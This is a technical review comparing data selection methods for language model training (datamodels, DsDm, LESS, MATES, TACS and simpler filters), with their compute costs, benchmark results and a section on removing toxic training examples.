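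Retraining is also much simpler. It uses the training program as it is and needs only a list of the examples in each run and one number for the result. That number can record any measurable outcome, including whether a robot completed its task. Gradient methods need an output that changes smoothly with the parameters, and metagradients also need exactly repeatable training and a program that can differentiate every step of the optimiser. The changes that make training smooth may produce a slightly different model from the one the developers meant to train.

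Someone fitting a datamodel can choose α to suit the share of the pool they plan to keep, whereas a metagradient is computed at one particular training set, and using it to choose data assumes that the slope there holds further away. The experimenter can also hold back some of the retrained models to test the datamodel's weights. Gradient scores come with no such check. After Lee and colleagues limited the derivative in the full 86-million-parameter run, every score was an ordinary finite number, and only retraining showed that the scores predicted almost nothing.

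## Selecting web text with small proxy models

*DsDm* is the main test of datamodels as a filter for pretraining data, the large body of text that a language model learns from first. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry used TRAK and four small models to estimate a weight for every sequence in C4. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on the text with the best weights. The largest did as well as a model trained on random text with twice the compute. But choosing the text took more compute than all of these final runs together, and the method assumes that text that helps a small model also helps a large one.

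### The pool, the targets and the scores

The researchers joined C4's web pages end to end and cut the result into 217 million sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each sequence is 3,000 to 6,000 characters long and can begin in the middle of one page and end in the middle of another, so the filter keeps or drops slices of text rather than whole documents.

They used four target tasks and split the examples of each:

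| Task | What the model has to do | Examples for selection | Examples for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage from a book | 2,577 | 2,570 |
| SQuAD | Answer a question about a Wikipedia passage | 23,107 | 10,557 |
| Jeopardy | Answer a trivia question from the quiz show | 876 | 876 |
| CS-Algorithms | Solve small puzzles, such as whether brackets match | 660 | 660 |

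The researchers also searched C4 for the test examples, in case a model could memorise the answers. They found six LAMBADA passages along with their answers and dropped them from the test.

Each of the four proxy models had 125 million parameters and trained on a random 38% of C4. For each proxy, the researchers computed the gradient of every sequence in the pool and randomly projected it down to 16,384 numbers. TRAK was designed for classifiers, which make one prediction per example, while a language model makes 1,023 predictions in a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The researchers treated each prediction as a separate classification and added up the log-odds of the correct tokens. They then averaged the datamodel weights over a task's target examples and kept the sequences that should lower the task's loss the most.

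### Filters based on resemblance

Two of the rival filters select text that resembles a target. The first, Classifier, is the method GPT-3's developers used to select web pages. A simple statistical model learns to distinguish the target text from ordinary C4 text by its words, and gives each sequence a score between 0 and 1. A random threshold lets some low-scoring text through to keep the selection varied. With the setting used in *DsDm*, a sequence that scores 0.9 has about a 32% chance of being selected, and one that scores 0.5 has less than a 1% chance.

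The second, DSIR (Data Selection with Importance Resampling), compares how often words and short phrases occur in the target and in the pool. A phrase that is twice as common in the target as in the pool doubles a sequence's weight each time it appears. DSIR then draws sequences at random, favouring those with high weights, so that the selection has roughly the same mix of phrases as the target.

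A third filter, SemDeDup, does not use a target. It groups the pool's sequences into 11,000 clusters by a model's internal representation of them, and keeps the sequences least similar to the centre of their cluster. Here it kept about a fifth of C4.

### One task at a time

In the first experiment, the researchers selected text separately for each of the four tasks and trained a new 125-million-parameter model on each selection. They measured the log-probability each model gave to the correct answers. Selection with datamodels did well on all four tasks. Classifier and DSIR matched it on LAMBADA but gave no consistent improvement over random text on the others. LAMBADA is the only task whose prompts contain no instructions, and the researchers suspect that counting phrases doesn't capture how instructions define a task.

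The small models trained on selected text also matched or beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on random text with ten times the compute. The small models had an advantage in this comparison, because each was trained on text chosen for the one task it was tested on. A higher log-probability also doesn't guarantee many more right answers, and even the best model rarely got a Jeopardy question right.

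The paper's main text and the conference version of *DsDm* give the length of these runs as 6 billion tokens, but the appendix lists 25,000 batches of 1,024 sequences, or about 26 billion tokens. The appendix is almost certainly right, because a run of that length takes 2.0 × 10¹⁹ operations, exactly a tenth of the larger model's 2.0 × 10²⁰. If the runs had used 6 billion tokens, the larger model would have needed about 44 times as much compute as each run, rather than ten times.

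Two further results suggest that the ranking is sound. Models did worse as the researchers kept a larger share of C4, even though every model trained on the same number of tokens and smaller selections had to be repeated more often. The researchers also trained a model on the sequences ranked worst for SQuAD, and it did much worse on SQuAD than models trained on random text. This directly tests the bottom of the ranking, which random subsets barely test.

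### Text that looks useless

A person would have thrown away much of the top-ranked text. For SQuAD, it includes an advertisement for help with an IBM certification exam, a product page for drumsticks, and a dictionary entry for "adventurer" followed by a long run of nearly identical sentences. One top sequence for Jeopardy repeats a phrase about photos of Ireland's national flower over and over. Another is a garbled list of actresses with stray descriptions in place of parts of some names.

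The sequences ranked worst for SQuAD were also messy, but many contained questions and answers. One was a transcript of an interview about machine learning and the brain. The researchers compare such text to mislabelled examples in a classification dataset, and suggest that leaving it out may explain part of the improvement.

They do not test why repetitive text might help. It may teach a model to copy from earlier in the text, which is useful for SQuAD because the answers are phrases from the passage. This guess is much easier to make after seeing the ranking.

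These samples come from the top and bottom 0.01% of the ranking, or about 22,000 sequences at each end. The data selected to train a large model includes millions of sequences, and most may look much more ordinary than these samples.

### Fifteen benchmarks

Developers usually want a model that is good at many tasks, including some they haven't thought of. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore selected text using an equal mix of LAMBADA, SQuAD and Jeopardy as the target, and tested the models on 15 other benchmarks. They trained four sizes of model, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each model made four passes over its selected text, so the largest needed about 3% of C4. For Classifier and DSIR, the researchers used the kind of target the methods' inventors had proposed, a mix of Wikipedia, books and popular web pages.

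The table shows average accuracy by type of benchmark:

| | 1.3B, random text | 1.3B, datamodel selection | 1.8B, random text, twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.8% | 54.4% | 56.4% |
| Language understanding | 61.2% | 60.5% | 63.1% |
| Reading comprehension | 27.1% | 33.0% | 29.3% |
| Symbolic problem solving | 9.0% | 9.4% | 7.2% |
| World knowledge | 29.7% | 34.3% | 35.4% |
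| All 15 benchmarks | 36.3% | 38.3% | 38.3% |

None of the other filters clearly beat randomly selected text. SemDeDup averaged 36.4%, Classifier 35.6% and DSIR 35.2%. The researchers suspect that Classifier and DSIR made the text cleaner but removed too much variety.

The compute multiplier of 2 comes from the bottom row, where selection and doubled compute give the same average, though their results on individual benchmarks are very different. Three benchmarks account for three quarters of the gain from selection: questions about news articles (up from 7.5% to 15.6%), questions about conversations (18.8% to 25.5%) and completing facts from Wikipedia (40.6% to 48.1%). Selection lowered accuracy on four benchmarks, including HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. HellaSwag accuracy fell by 2.6 points with selection and rose by 5.2 with doubled compute, so this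 selection is worse than random text for someone who mainly cares about that kind of task.

The multiplier also depends somewhat on luck. On the three symbolic problem benchmarks, the 1.8-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller model trained on random text, probably by chance, since all the models did badly on them. Without those benchmarks, the larger model averages 46.0% and the model trained on selected text averages 45.6%, so the multiplier would be a little below 2.

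The biggest gains came on benchmarks that resemble the targets, as the researchers intended. They recommend choosing targets similar to the tasks a model will face. In tests with 760-million-parameter models, selecting for SQuAD alone helped most with reading comprehension, and selecting for Jeopardy alone helped most with world knowledge. Selecting for LAMBADA alone made world knowledge worse than with random text. Selecting for all three together gave the best overall average.

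The method's advantage over Classifier and DSIR doesn't come only from a better choice of targets. When the researchers gave both filters the same three tasks as targets, neither did better than random selection.

### The compute bill

The appendix of *DsDm* measures compute in forward-backward passes, each of which runs one sequence through a proxy model and computes the gradient. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass takes 7.7 × 10¹¹ operations. The last column compares the compute for each step with that for training the 1.3-billion-parameter model once.

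| Step | Passes | Operations | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train four proxies on 82 million sequences each | 328 million | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 |
| Compute gradients for the pool with each proxy | 868 million | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 3.3 |
| Compute gradients for the target examples | 30,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0001 |
| Total | 1.2 billion | 9.2 × 10²⁰ | 4.6 |

Computing gradients for the pool takes about 73% of the selection compute, and training the proxies takes the other 27%. Selection uses a tiny fraction of the compute that retraining would, but still 4.6 times as much as the run it was meant to improve. The final runs on selected text at all four model sizes took less than a third as much compute as the selection.

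The researchers nevertheless argue that the method takes relatively little compute in practice, because the amount depends on the small proxies, while the models that developers actually train are much larger. At the time, those models had roughly 3 to 175 billion parameters, so one of their gradients took between 24 and 1,400 times as much compute as a proxy's. The argument is reasonable for large final runs, but none of the runs in the paper was large enough for it to apply.

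With a multiplier of 2, selection saves as much compute as each final run uses. It would take five runs of the 1.3-billion-parameter model to save as much compute as the selection itself required. A single final run could save that much if it used at least 9.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which at 20 tokens per parameter means a model with about 2.8 billion parameters.

### Is the projection free?

This estimate may be too low. *DsDm* leaves out the compute for shortening the gradients, because shortening them took less than 1% of the time needed to produce them. *Small-to-Large Generalization*, a later paper by Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, counts it. A plain matrix multiplication that shortens a gradient to k numbers takes about 2k operations per parameter. For k = 16,384, that is 32,768 operations per parameter, compared with 6,144 for computing the gradient.

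By that count, the whole selection would take about 4.5 × 10²¹ operations, or 22 final runs. Time and operations are different measures, and GPUs multiply large matrices far more efficiently than they compute a separate gradient for each example. Even so, that alone seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The table gives the smallest model for which a single final run would repay the selection, using both counts and assuming 20 training tokens per parameter:

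| Compute multiplier | Projection free | Projection counted in full |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 billion parameters | 6.1 billion |
| 1.5 | 3.9 billion | 8.6 billion |
| 1.2 | 6.2 billion | 14 billion |
| 1.1 | 8.8 billion | 19 billion |

Even the most pessimistic entry amounts to a fairly modest training run for a large company. The researchers did not try to reduce the compute, so it could also come down. With one proxy instead of four, the total without projection would be about 1.15 final runs, but they did not test how much worse the selection would be.

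### Reusing the gradients and enlarging the pool

Reusing the shortened gradients for another task requires storing about 28 terabytes for the four proxies, at two bytes per number, which is manageable. Selecting data for the new task then requires computing gradients only for its target examples and taking their inner products with the stored gradients.

The compute needed for selection stays fixed only if the pool does, and a larger final run eventually needs a larger pool. At 20 tokens per parameter and four passes, a model with 8.8 billion parameters would need about 20% of C4 instead of 3%. The selection would have to include much lower-ranked sequences, so the multiplier would probably fall. A model with 70 billion parameters would need more text than C4 contains.

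Suppose the pool also grows, and the developers of a 70-billion-parameter model still keep the best 3% and train on it four times. They would need a pool of about 12 trillion tokens, more than 50 times the size of C4. Computing its gradients with four 125-million-parameter proxies would take about 6% as much compute as the final run, or 38% with the projection counted in full. This share falls as the final model grows because a larger model raises the compute for the final run but not for the proxies. It would not fall in this way if the method retrained models whose size was a fixed fraction of the final model's. But the calculation assumes that proxies of this size can still choose good text for a model 560 times larger.

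### Influence across model sizes

*DsDm* supports that assumption only over a small range. Its proxies had about a tenth as many parameters as the largest model trained on the data they selected, and each took about a third as much compute.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry tested larger gaps in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They built ten training sets, taking some from single sources such as Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and Markdown files, and selecting others with datamodels, DSIR or Classifier. One set contained the text that datamodels had ranked worst for SQuAD. They trained small and large language models on each set and measured their losses on six test sets. If small models are good proxies, a training set that gives a small model a low loss should also give a large model a low loss.

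The large models had 760 million parameters. For proxies with 57 million parameters, which took 175 times less compute to train, these were the values of R², the share of the variation in the large models' losses that a straight-line fit to the small models' losses explains:

| C4 | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | TriviaQA | The Pile | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

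(The appendix describes the small models in this comparison as having 82 million parameters and taking 85 times less compute. The gap is large either way.)

These values are high, and a proxy could be informative without being good at the task. On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, some small models did no better than guessing, but their losses still tracked those of the large models. Loss can change smoothly with the training data long before a model answers better than chance.

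The smallest proxies, with about 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, were less reliable. Their losses still tracked the large models' losses closely on four of the test sets, but less closely on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. SQuAD was one of the targets in *DsDm*. The agreement was strong for most individual HellaSwag examples but weaker for individual SQuAD questions.

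The comparison is a fairly easy test because the training sets are so different. A model trained only on Markdown files will probably be bad at predicting stories whatever its size, and a few such cases can produce a high R² among ten points. A filter must distinguish much more finely between sequences from the same crawl. The low R² for SQuAD is a reason for caution here, since four of the ten training sets came from methods that used SQuAD as their target.

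### Selecting with proxies of different sizes

The researchers also tested whether a proxy's weights for individual training examples apply to a larger model, but only for image classifiers. They computed TRAK scores with networks of various widths and used the scores to predict the outputs of the widest network when it was trained on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 with proxies about 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it fell sharply only with even smaller proxies.

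Losing about 10% of the score with a proxy 1,000 times smaller is impressive, but the scores are low even for the full-sized network. TRAK may capture only the most obvious influences, which are the most likely to be the same in every network. Khaddaj and his co-authors warn that better estimation methods could change the trade-off.

For text, they tested selection directly, choosing from 160 billion tokens of the data that the company MosaicML collected for its MPT language models, with LAMBADA and SQuAD as targets. They estimated weights with proxies of 125, 350 and 760 million parameters, using three models of each size, and trained a 760-million-parameter model on each selection. With every proxy size, the selected text improved accuracy considerably over random text. The improvement started to shrink once the proxies' training compute fell to about a quarter of the final model's.

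This is good evidence that proxies don't need to be the same size as the final model, but the paper's introduction makes a much stronger claim, that proxies can be orders of magnitude smaller without losing effectiveness. The stronger claim seems to hold for images. For text, the smallest proxies took 34 times less compute to train than the final model, and the data selected with them was useful but not the best.

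Smaller proxies also save less compute than these ratios suggest. Under compute-optimal training, a model with a sixth of the parameters takes about 34 times less compute to train, because it also trains on less text. But every proxy has to process the whole pool to compute gradients, so the total compute for selection falls only about sixfold. By the paper's estimates, which include projection, using three 125-million-parameter proxies took as much compute as about 19 final runs, compared with about 115 for three proxies the size of the final model.

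Neither paper tested text selection for a final model with more than about ten times as many parameters as its proxies. Even if projection took no compute and the multiplier were 2, a single final run would need a model 22 times the size of the 125-million-parameter proxies to save as much compute as the selection in *DsDm* used. It is unknown whether the multiplier would hold at that size, and a larger proxy that preserved more of it would also increase the compute needed for selection.

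## Comparing datamodels with cheaper filters

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use it to choose data or to train. A filter that needs a lot of compute is worth using only if the final model turns out better than it would have with a simpler filter and more training. Yin and Rush (2024) tested this in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* by fine-tuning more than 600 language models, and the filters that needed less compute usually produced better models for the same total compute.

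### One budget for selection and training

Yin and Rush require that training and selection together fit within a compute budget K:

cost of training on the chosen subset + cost of scoring every example in the pool ≤ K

The second term doesn't shrink when the developer keeps fewer examples, because a filter has to score the examples it rejects too. They compared four classes of filter:

- **Word statistics.** BM25, a formula from search engines, scores a text by the words it shares with the target examples.
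- **Embeddings.** A model with 220 million parameters turns each text into a list of numbers, and the filter keeps the texts closest to the target examples.
- **Perplexity.** A language model reads each text once, and the filter ranks texts by how badly the model predicts them.
- **Gradients.** LESS keeps the examples whose gradients point in the same direction as those of the target examples.

The pool held 95.7 million tokens of instructions and answers. A model with seven billion parameters did the scoring for perplexity and LESS. The table, calculated from Yin and Rush's estimates, gives the selection cost as a share of the compute for training once on the whole pool:

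| Size of the final model | Embeddings | Perplexity | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1% | 34% | 184% |
| 13 billion | 0.5% | 18% | 98% |
| 70 billion | 0.1% | 3% | 17% |

BM25 takes almost no compute. For the smallest model, LESS takes more compute than training on the whole pool, so it could do better than full training only if the rejected data made the model worse. For the largest model, choosing 5% of the pool with LESS and training on it takes about 22% of the compute of a full pass. The same compute would be enough to train on about 22% of the pool if BM25 chose the data.

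Yin and Rush measured performance on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), hard reasoning (BBH) and following instructions (IFEval). When they counted only training compute, LESS was the best filter. When they also counted the compute used for selection, BM25 and embeddings beat perplexity and LESS at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Perplexity and LESS, which need more compute, did better only at 70 billion parameters, once the training set exceeded about 5% of the pool.

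To estimate where the advantage changes hands, they fitted a curve to the results:

P = P₀ + (P_max − P₀)(1 − exp(−λC / C_full))

P₀ is performance before fine-tuning, P_max is the highest performance any amount of data can give, C is the total compute for selection and training, and C_full is the compute for training on the whole pool. A method with a larger λ gains more from each unit of compute. Extrapolating from the two smaller models, Yin and Rush estimate that the final model must be about five times the size of the scoring model for perplexity-based selection to be worth the compute, and about ten times for gradient-based selection.

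These ratios are rough. The formula implies that compute spent on selection improves the model even if no training follows, which is impossible. It also assumes that every method reaches the same performance after training on the whole pool. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear exception. On TyDiQA, a question-answering test in several languages, a model trained on the full CoT pool of worked reasoning examples scored 47.5, while models trained on the 5% chosen by LESS averaged 62.6. More training on the unfiltered pool might never close such a gap.

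Filters that need little compute have also improved. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay*, propose CAP, which needs no gradients and no target examples. CAP runs the model on a training answer and on the model's own answer to the same prompt, then compares the internal representations. Differences in the early layers mostly reflect style, so CAP scores an example by the part of the late-layer difference that the early layers don't predict. This takes one short generation and two forward passes per example.

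Across tests in maths, code and science, CAP's average gain over the untuned model was nearly 1.9 times that of random selection and 35% larger than that of the best rival filter, from a group that included LESS. But Wang and colleagues matched the methods only on the number of training examples, so the comparison doesn't account for the compute used to select them. With 8,000 examples per subject, random selection averaged 46.0%, against 44.4% for IFD, a filter that estimates how hard an instruction is to follow.

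### Measuring a sample and predicting the rest

One way to make influence estimates affordable is to measure a small sample and predict the rest. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, did this while pretraining language models on C4:

1. Train on random text for the first 10,000 steps.
2. Take a sample of held-out texts. For each one, train the current model on it for a single step and record how much the loss on a reference task changes.
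3. Fine-tune BERT-base, a small language model, to predict that change from the text alone.
4. Use BERT to score the whole pool, and sample 20% of it with a preference for high scores.
5. Train on the selection for 10,000 steps, then repeat from step 2.

The repetition matters because the most useful text changes as the model learns.

Yu and colleagues trained models with 410 million and one billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks, with selection compute as a share of training compute:

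| Method | Accuracy, 410M | Selection cost | Accuracy, 1B | Selection cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5% | 0 | 46.4% | 0 |
| DSIR | 44.3% | about 0 | 46.3% | about 0 |
| SemDeDup | 45.2% | 23% | 47.1% | 8% |
| DsDm | 44.9% | 69% | 46.7% | 25% |
| LESS | 44.6% | 3,780% | not listed | not listed |
| MATES | 45.8% | 28% | 47.5% | 13% |

MATES reached a given accuracy with less than half the total compute of random selection, so it could save more compute than it spent on selection in the first run. The gains of 1.3 and 1.1 points are modest, though. If the benchmarks are treated as independent, the published standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 0.45 points in each average, not counting variation between training seeds. The comparison also used a version of DsDm with about a twentieth of the original's selection compute.

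Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, retested MATES on a different collection of web text. They took a one-billion-parameter model at two points in its pretraining and trained it for 200 more steps on selected text. These are the average scores on seven benchmarks:

| Method | From step 10,000 | From step 30,000 | Total compute, relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|
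| Random | 46.7% | 49.8% | 1 |
| BM25 | 47.5% | 50.3% | 1 |
| Educational-value classifier | 47.7% | 50.6% | 1.07 |
| MATES | 47.8% | 50.1% | 1.13 |
| Gradient similarity | 47.6% | 50.3% | 11 |

The classifier, which rates how educational a page is, matched MATES at the earlier point and beat it at the later one. Jiao and colleagues also selected text by its measured one-step influence, which avoids BERT's prediction errors. This method scored 50.4% at the later point, slightly below the classifier, so a better predictor wouldn't have been enough to match the classifier. However, MATES has little opportunity to adapt to the model in 200 steps, and adapting may be its main advantage in a longer training run.

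### Storing gradients for the next target

LESS, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024, reuses the same candidate gradients for many target tasks. It fine-tunes the model briefly on a small random part of the pool and computes every candidate's gradient at several checkpoints. It adjusts these gradients for the Adam optimiser, compresses each to 8,192 numbers and stores them. For each target task, it computes the target examples' gradients and keeps the candidates whose gradients are closest to them in direction, as measured by cosine similarity.

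Yin and Rush report that, on one A100 GPU, LESS takes six hours for the short fine-tuning, 48 hours for the gradients and under a minute for the comparison, so a new target adds little work. Even so, when they spread its compute over several tasks, LESS needed between 5 and 20 tasks to beat the filters that use less compute in most of their tests with 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

The benefit of LESS depends heavily on the task. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a model with three billion parameters, on the best 5% of each of four instruction pools. They tested LESS alongside two other methods, ToV and TACS. Like LESS, ToV ("train on validation") trains briefly on part of the pool. It then makes a small update on the target examples and measures how much each candidate's loss falls. TACS, their own method, trains briefly on the target examples alone. It scores each candidate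 by the fraction of its loss that is lost between an early checkpoint and a later one, so a candidate whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5 scores 0.25.

| | TyDiQA | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.0 | 56.2 | 48.6 |
| Random 5% | 48.1 | 55.7 | 47.4 |
| LESS | 59.7 | 55.7 | 47.6 |
| ToV | 57.5 | 54.9 | 47.9 |
| TACS | 60.9 | 56.1 | 47.9 |

On TyDiQA, all three filters beat random selection by a wide margin. On MMLU and BBH, the untuned model scored higher than the average for any filter, so it was better not to train on this data for those tasks. Jiao and colleagues tested LESS with a larger Llama model and a different data pool, and found that it did no better than random selection on MMLU, BBH or a maths test, although they used gradients from only one checkpoint.

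LESS can also be unstable. When Yang and colleagues changed only the data for the brief fine-tuning, the overlap between the top 500 examples from different versions ranged from 7% to 67%, and the resulting TyDiQA scores ranged from 57.4 to 62.6. TACS avoids this source of variation because its reference model never trains on the pool.

### Many pools or many targets

The cheapest of these three methods depends on which computations it can reuse. From their measurements, Yang and colleagues derived formulas for the GPU-hours needed for m pools and k targets:

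- LESS: 46.38m + 0.15mk
- ToV: 1.06m + 10.04mk
- TACS: 2.64k + 4.21mk

Nearly all the computation in LESS goes into calculating gradients for each pool, which can be reused for any number of targets. TACS trains one model per target and can reuse it for every pool, but every candidate has to be run through that model. ToV must also score every candidate again for each target, and its scoring takes longer. Only the second row below comes from a complete experiment. The others follow from the formulas and assume pools of similar average size, about 68,000 examples.

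| Pools | Targets | LESS | ToV | TACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 47 | 11 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 187 | 125 | 58 |
| 20 | 1 | 931 | 222 | 87 |
| 1 | 20 | 49 | 202 | 137 |

By these formulas, TACS always takes less time than ToV. LESS becomes faster than TACS at seven targets for one pool, ten for four pools, and 12 for a large number of pools. These figures exclude the final training runs. In the second case, LESS stored about 35 gigabytes for scoring and TACS less than 7 megabytes.

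Yang and colleagues did not compare TACS with BM25 or embeddings. By Yin and Rush's method of estimating compute, the two forward passes that TACS needs for each candidate would take about two thirds as much compute as training a model of the same size once on the pool. TACS therefore takes little compute for a model-based filter, but BM25 is still a sensible first choice when the final model is small.

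### Finding toxic training data

Sometimes the goal is to remove a few bad examples from a pool. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe conversations into 10,000 ordinary ones and gave each method 10 to 30 other unsafe examples as a guide. They repeated this with three unsafe datasets. In a harder version, they added conversations in which a chatbot refuses a harmful request. These resemble the unsafe examples but are worth keeping.

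The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one, and under 0.01 for a random ranking.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a text classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3, a text classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Similarity of representations, 8B model | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, 1B Pythia model | 0.704 | 0.515 |
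| LESS, 8B Llama model | 0.627 | 0.372 |

WildGuard is the safer choice when the pool contains refusals. Attribution works best when the unsafe examples share an obvious pattern and no other examples in the pool resemble them. For JailbreakBench, a set of requests for harmful content, LESS scored a perfect 1.0 with both one-billion-parameter models, but adding refusals lowered this to 0.48 and 0.60. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* also reports that distractors make attribution worse. It proposes scoring individual tokens and combining only the highest scores in each document.

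Finding unsafe examples and making a model safer turned out to be different things. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that each method ranked as most unsafe, retrained, and measured how often the model fully complied with harmful requests. Averaged over three models and three unsafe datasets, these were the rates:

| Training data | Full compliance |
|---|---|
| Everything | 49.6% |
| 30 examples removed by WildGuard | 48.9% |
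| 30 examples removed by similarity of representations | 47.1% |
| 30 examples removed by LESS | 40.7% |
| Ordinary conversations only | 40.1% |

LESS had the lowest rate of any filter in all nine cases, even though WildGuard was better at finding unsafe examples on average. Perhaps LESS found the examples that most affected the model, while WildGuard found those that looked worst. But the individual results are noisy. For the largest model on JailbreakBench, removing examples by similarity raised compliance from 60% to 74%, although that method had ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly. The retraining tests left out refusals, so they don't show whether LESS would keep its advantage in the harder version.

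Compute is not a serious obstacle for a pool this small. For the eight-billion-parameter model, LESS took nine hours on an A6000 GPU, compared with 24 hours for fine-tuning. EK-FAC, a more elaborate influence-function method, took 12 hours for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with four hours for fine-tuning, and needed too much memory and compute for the larger model.

### What to do with an influential example

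Researchers disagree about how to use influence scores. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that a ranking of documents is useful mainly for the run that produced it. They propose finding what the influential documents have in common, building a classifier for that property that takes little compute to run, and testing it on new data. Later runs could then use the classifier without computing new attribution scores.

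Matlin and colleagues propose a strict test. Researchers would compute attribution scores on a pool of ten billion tokens, extract a property from them, and use it to select training data from a different pool. Competing filters, such as perplexity and quality classifiers, would get the same total compute and could use whatever they saved on filtering for more training. If the new criterion failed to beat the best competitor for two different abilities, Matlin and colleagues would consider their position refuted at that scale. They report no experiments of their own. Driss and colleagues' learned formula for importance weights is a promising precedent because it improved models larger than the one that produced it, but it has not passed this test.

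Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give a reason to doubt that keeping or dropping influential examples will achieve much. They used influence functions to find the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to most help or harm a behaviour, then deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers. They tried to make four language models admit more often that a question had no reliable answer. Deleting or reweighting examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting worked much better, and it worked better on influential examples than on random ones.

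They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in a seven-billion-parameter model. On one set of harmful prompts, the unmodified training data gave a safety score of 0.792. The changes gave these scores:

| Change | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double their weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Delete them | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Rewrite the answers as refusals | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
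| Rewrite the answers to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Doubling the weight of the "helpful" examples and deleting the "harmful" ones both lowered the score slightly, though each should have raised it. Rewriting the "helpful" examples as refusals raised it by nearly nine points, while rewriting random examples barely changed it. However, the model with the higher score also refused many more harmless requests. The last row suggests that influence scores aren't always needed to make a model less safe, since rewriting random examples did almost as much damage as rewriting those chosen by influence score.

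These results don't contradict the large gains on TyDiQA, because the study by Luo and colleagues changed only 2.5% of the training set, while the TyDiQA experiments discarded 95% of each pool. But Luo and colleagues' results are good evidence that influence scores aren't worth computing just to delete or reweight a few examples. The effect of LESS on toxic data is an exception, and that experiment is worth repeating with more training seeds.

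Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment that partly supports both views. In it, Coalson and colleagues (2025) traced toxic output in a small language model to its training documents. Dropping the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%, while penalising about 2% of the tokens during training reduced it by a factor of 4 to 10. Penalising the same tokens also worked for larger models trained on the same text. The influence scores were useful, but deleting whole documents was a poor way to use them. Nobody has yet shown that the same criterion works on a different collection of text, or that it beats a low-compute toxicity classifier once the compute used to find the tokens is included.

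### Which filter to use

Retraining is often too expensive for choosing examples but affordable for checking a choice. Yang and colleagues sorted a pool of 15,011 instructions by TACS score and trained on seven separate bands, each containing 5% of the pool. The average TyDiQA scores over three seeds were:

| Position in the ranking | TyDiQA score |
|---|---|
| Top 5% | 63.6 |
| 15–20% | 58.2 |
| 30–35% | 55.5 |
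| 47.5–52.5% | 43.8 |
| 65–70% | 37.5 |
| 80–85% | 42.3 |
| Bottom 5% | 27.3 |

The untuned model scored 42.0, so examples below the middle of the ranking mostly didn't help or made the model worse. Each of the 21 runs made four passes over its own data, and together they equal about four passes over the whole pool. Training on only the top, middle and bottom bands, with one seed each, would take about 0.6 passes over the pool. This check would reveal a useless ranking before the larger run, but it wouldn't find the best possible subset.

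Using retraining to choose individual examples is harder to justify. Even with a pool of 1,000, training one half-size model per example takes as much compute as 500 full runs. MAGIC needs far less, but still too much to justify for a single final run unless the scores come from a smaller model.

The table gives a starting point for each case. "Size ratio" means the final model's size divided by the scoring model's size. The limits of five and ten come from Yin and Rush's fine-tuning experiments and may differ for other data.

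| Pool | Final runs | Targets | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data of any size | One, size ratio below 5 | One | BM25 or embeddings |
| Up to a few hundred thousand examples | One, size ratio 5 to 10 | One | Perplexity or TACS |
| Up to a few hundred thousand examples | One, size ratio above 10 | One | TACS or LESS |
| Several pools, or one that keeps changing | One or more per pool | Fewer than about ten | TACS |
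| One fixed fine-tuning pool | One per target | More than about ten | LESS |
| Web text | One long pretraining run | One broad target | A quality classifier or MATES |
| Web text that rarely changes | Several large runs | Several | Stored gradients from small proxies, as in DsDm |
| Mostly safe data with some toxic examples | One or more | A familiar kind of harm | A text classifier |
| Mostly safe data with no harmless look-alikes | One or more | A behaviour with known examples | LESS, followed by a retraining check |
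| Dozens of sources or topics | One or more large runs | One or many | Retraining small proxies on different mixtures |
| Up to a few thousand examples, with a fast model | Hundreds, or accuracy matters most | One or many | Datamodels fitted by retraining |
| Any pool, before an expensive run | One | One or many | Retraining on a few score bands to check the chosen filter |
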